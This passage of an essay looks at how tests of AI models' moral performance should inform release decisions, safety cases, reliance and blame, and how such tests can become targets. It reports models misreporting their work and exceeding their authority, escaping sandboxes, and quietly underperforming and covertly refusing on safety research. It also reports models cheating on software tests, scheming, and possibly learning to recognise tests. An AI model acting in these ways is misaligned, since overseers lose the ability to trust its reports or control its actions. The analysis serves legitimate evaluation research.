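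The same reasoning applies to the bank's assistant. Suppose it fails once in 100 uses, and each use brings a benefit of 0.5 in whatever unit the bank chooses. If a failure causes a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.01 per use, far less than the benefit, so the bank is justified in using the assistant. If a failure causes a loss of 100, the expected loss is 1 per use, twice the benefit, so the bank isn't justified. The table gives the failure rate at which the expected loss would equal the benefit. It also shows how many trials in a row the assistant would have to pass before a tester could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was below that level.

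| Cost of a failure | Expected loss per use at 1 failure in 100 | Break-even failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 50% | 5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1% | 299 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5% | 598 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005% | about 60,000 |

The assistant is the same in every row. A tester who wanted 99 per cent confidence would need 919 trials instead of 598, and Rudner quoted a statistics textbook as saying there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. Someone who thinks no number of helped customers can make up for a ruined one will reject the whole calculation, but he still has to decide what risk of ruin to accept, unless he would never release any assistant.

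One can object that the tester should just report the failure rate and let the bank decide whether it is low enough. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a rate of 1 in 100 has already accepted the hypothesis that the rate is 1 in 100. This isn't fully convincing, because a tester can give a range of possible rates and the probability of each without accepting any of them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's argument deserved criticism, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

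Testers often do a similar job. Before reporting a rate, a tester has to decide whether an assistant calling a hopeless plan "ambitious" counts as a failure. She will count it as one if she worries mostly about ruined customers, but may not if she worries about discouraging people. The number the bank receives therefore reflects her judgement.

### Who set the bar for Astra

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes a release decision of this kind. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to exceed its authority without checking with the user. These tests operationalise two kinds of moral performance, honesty about one's own work and respect for limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model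 "didn't quite meet the bar" on either, and that safety always involves a trade-off.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing hard tasks instead of giving up early, a fault the company calls "model laziness". An agent that pushes past obstacles is more useful, but it is also more likely to push past one it should have respected. Wherever OpenAI sets the threshold, it is deciding how much finished work is worth one unauthorised act.

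Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This fault is close to one of the two that stopped the release of GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have judged it less serious, decided that better conduct elsewhere made up for it, or lowered its standard. Jain had described the standard without giving a figure, so a customer who has only that description can't tell which explanation is right.

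Anthropic has to make a similar judgement about its sandbox tests, which measure respect for limits by how often a model escapes. Whether Claude Opus 5.5's escape rate of 3.3 per cent is low enough depends on how much harm an escape would do and how often the same temptation arises in real work. Expected loss can't be calculated directly from rates in deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its hardest conversations don't represent ordinary use.

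A developer that sets its own pass mark may also bear only part of the cost of a failure. Suppose each use earns the developer 0.2 and has a total benefit of 0.5, while a failure costs 100 in all, of which the developer bears 10. If one use in 100 fails, the developer's expected loss per use is 0.1, so it profits from the release, but the expected loss to everybody is 1, twice the total benefit. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety verification.

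Developers could also make these judgements explicit in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the bank's assistant, the developer might claim that fewer than one customer in 10,000 will lose their savings because of flattery, give the trial results as evidence, argue that the trials resemble real conversations, and explain why one in 10,000 is acceptable. A critic can challenge any of these steps. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case still contains the value judgement that Rudner identified, but someone has to defend it.

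A developer can decide whether to release a system without proof that it is a moral agent. Evidence of moral performance may be enough if the system has a narrow job and its operator can easily catch and repair its failures. An agent that works alone for hours will face situations that no test covered, so its developer also needs some evidence of moral competence.

### Relying on its advice

A woman who asks an assistant whether to move her mother into a care home usually can't check whether its answer is right. She therefore needs evidence that the assistant is competent enough to answer her question as well as it has answered other people's. High public ratings, such as those GPT-4o received for its moral advice, are only weak evidence of this.

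She needs less of this evidence if she asks only for considerations and weighs them herself. She can see without help that the distance from her own house matters. The main danger is then that the assistant leaves something out, such as what her mother wanted before she became ill. Following the assistant's recommendation is riskier because she also relies on it to weigh the considerations, and the models tested in MoReBench met fewer than half the criteria for weighing.

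An organisation that offers one assistant to a million people needs stronger evidence than any one of those people does. A human counsellor who always advises people to leave things alone may mislead a few hundred clients, and other counsellors will have the opposite bias, but a model with the same bias would push all its users toward inaction. Even a competent model won't satisfy someone who agrees with Sparrow that the value of moral advice depends on who gives it.

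### Blaming it

Blame requires moral agency, which none of these tests measures. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) describes James Moor's four groups: (1) things that have ethical effects, such as a watch that makes its owner punctual; (2) machines with safety built into their design, such as an aircraft's collision-avoidance system; (3) machines that reason about ethical conflicts; and (4) full ethical agents, which have self-awareness, intentions and free will. Czyszczoń puts most current AI systems in the second group. A good enough score on moral reasoning might justify moving a language model into the third. It wouldn't show that the model had free will, and responsibility also depends on a standing that other people grant.

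A bank can correct or withdraw an assistant that flatters customers without blaming it, much as a garage replaces faulty brakes.

Test results are more useful for deciding which people to blame. Czyszczoń describes the fear that systems which learn may act unpredictably and leave nobody clearly responsible. Czyszczoń also describes Joanna Bryson's warning, similar to Véliz's, that treating machines as agents can shift blame away from their designers. A published test makes it harder to shift blame, since a company can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen a fault it had measured. If a customer loses money because GPT-6.2 left a known obstacle out of a report, OpenAI's own finding will bear on whether the company took enough care. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason not to test for faults.

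### When the test becomes the target

Once decisions rest on a test, developers have a reason to train systems to pass it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target.

OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to measure scheming, which is pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). They then trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. The models may have become more honest, but OpenAI acknowledged that the models may also have become better at noticing tests.

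A measure can also reward the wrong conduct from the start. In late August 2026 OpenAI began receiving complaints that GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing poor work on AI safety research. According to Inc. Russia, the company found that the model completed 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist in safety tasks, compared with 16 per cent in capabilities tasks. When the model judged a request unsafe, it sometimes stopped work without telling the researcher, when it should have refused openly. OpenAI suspects that safety training accidentally rewarded this, and it found one grading tool that gave covert refusals higher scores than open ones. Training a model to score well on that tool would make it look safer but less honest in practice.

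Scores can mislead even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an assistant on 100 plans each, and every version has a true failure rate of 5 per cent. If the developer releases the version with the best score, there is about a 53 per cent chance that it failed no more than once in the test. The developer could then report a failure rate of 1 per cent or less, although the true rate is 5 per cent.

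Testers can reduce the problem by using new test material. In some of OpenAI's tests of Astra's resistance to attack, half the prompts came from an attacking program that the company hadn't used to produce training data. This helps detect memorised answers. But the new prompts become a target too if developers keep adjusting a model until it does well on them.

An unusually clean record can therefore be a reason for more testing. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the organisation's software tasks more than any other publicly tested model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR was somewhat reassured by such obvious misbehaviour, because testers would probably notice more serious problems too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to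 avoid detection.

### Who decides what the test rewards

When many developers train towards the same test, the people who wrote it gain influence over how AI systems behave. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) explains how this influence grows. The writers of a benchmark label some answers desirable and others undesirable. If the benchmark becomes popular, developers compete on it and adjust their systems to fit the labels. Journalists report the scores, and buyers and regulators rely on them. Eventually people treat the labels as facts about what is good and forget that somebody chose them.

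Their example closest to ethics is toxic language. The benchmark RealToxicityPrompts uses a program, Perspective API, to score how hateful or toxic a text is. Researchers came to accept the program's scores as the standard, despite its biases, and included the benchmark in larger assessments of responsible AI. A developer who trains a model to score well on the benchmark adopts the program's definition of toxicity, perhaps without considering another.

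Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who counted powerlessness and cultural imperialism among the forms of oppression. They think users are powerless when their decisions are guided by scores they can't examine or contest. Cultural imperialism occurs when a dominant group's standards are treated as everyone's. Both can arise unintentionally when many researchers sensibly choose the test that others already use. MoReBench could contribute to cultural imperialism if it became the usual test of moral reasoning, since most of the people who wrote its criteria came from three countries.

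Most of Branford and Kraft's evidence concerns benchmarks in general, so it is less clear how much power the writers of moral tests have. Publishing a test also lets critics examine it. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin could dispute the labels in ETHICS because they could read the questions, and Zhu and Lazar could rewrite MoReBench's criteria. Branford and Kraft would probably answer that a good criticism doesn't change which benchmark everyone uses. They accept that science needs some shared standards, but want regulators to support local, regularly repeated evaluations that the people affected can contest. Local evaluations would make it harder to compare a system tested in Nairobi with one tested in Toronto. That is a serious problem for a developer comparing two versions, but less serious for a hospital in Nairobi deciding whether to rely on a system's advice.

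Whoever decides whether to release an AI system would still set the standard without tests. A bank director who releases an assistant on a good feeling has still accepted some rate of failure and some view of what counts as failure. Her customers can't object to either, because she hasn't stated them. Rudner similarly argued that scientists don't become more objective by ignoring their value judgements, because they then make those judgements haphazardly. If, before testing a model, OpenAI published the rate of misreporting at which it would hold the model back, customers could object that the rate was too high and could check each new version of Astra against it.
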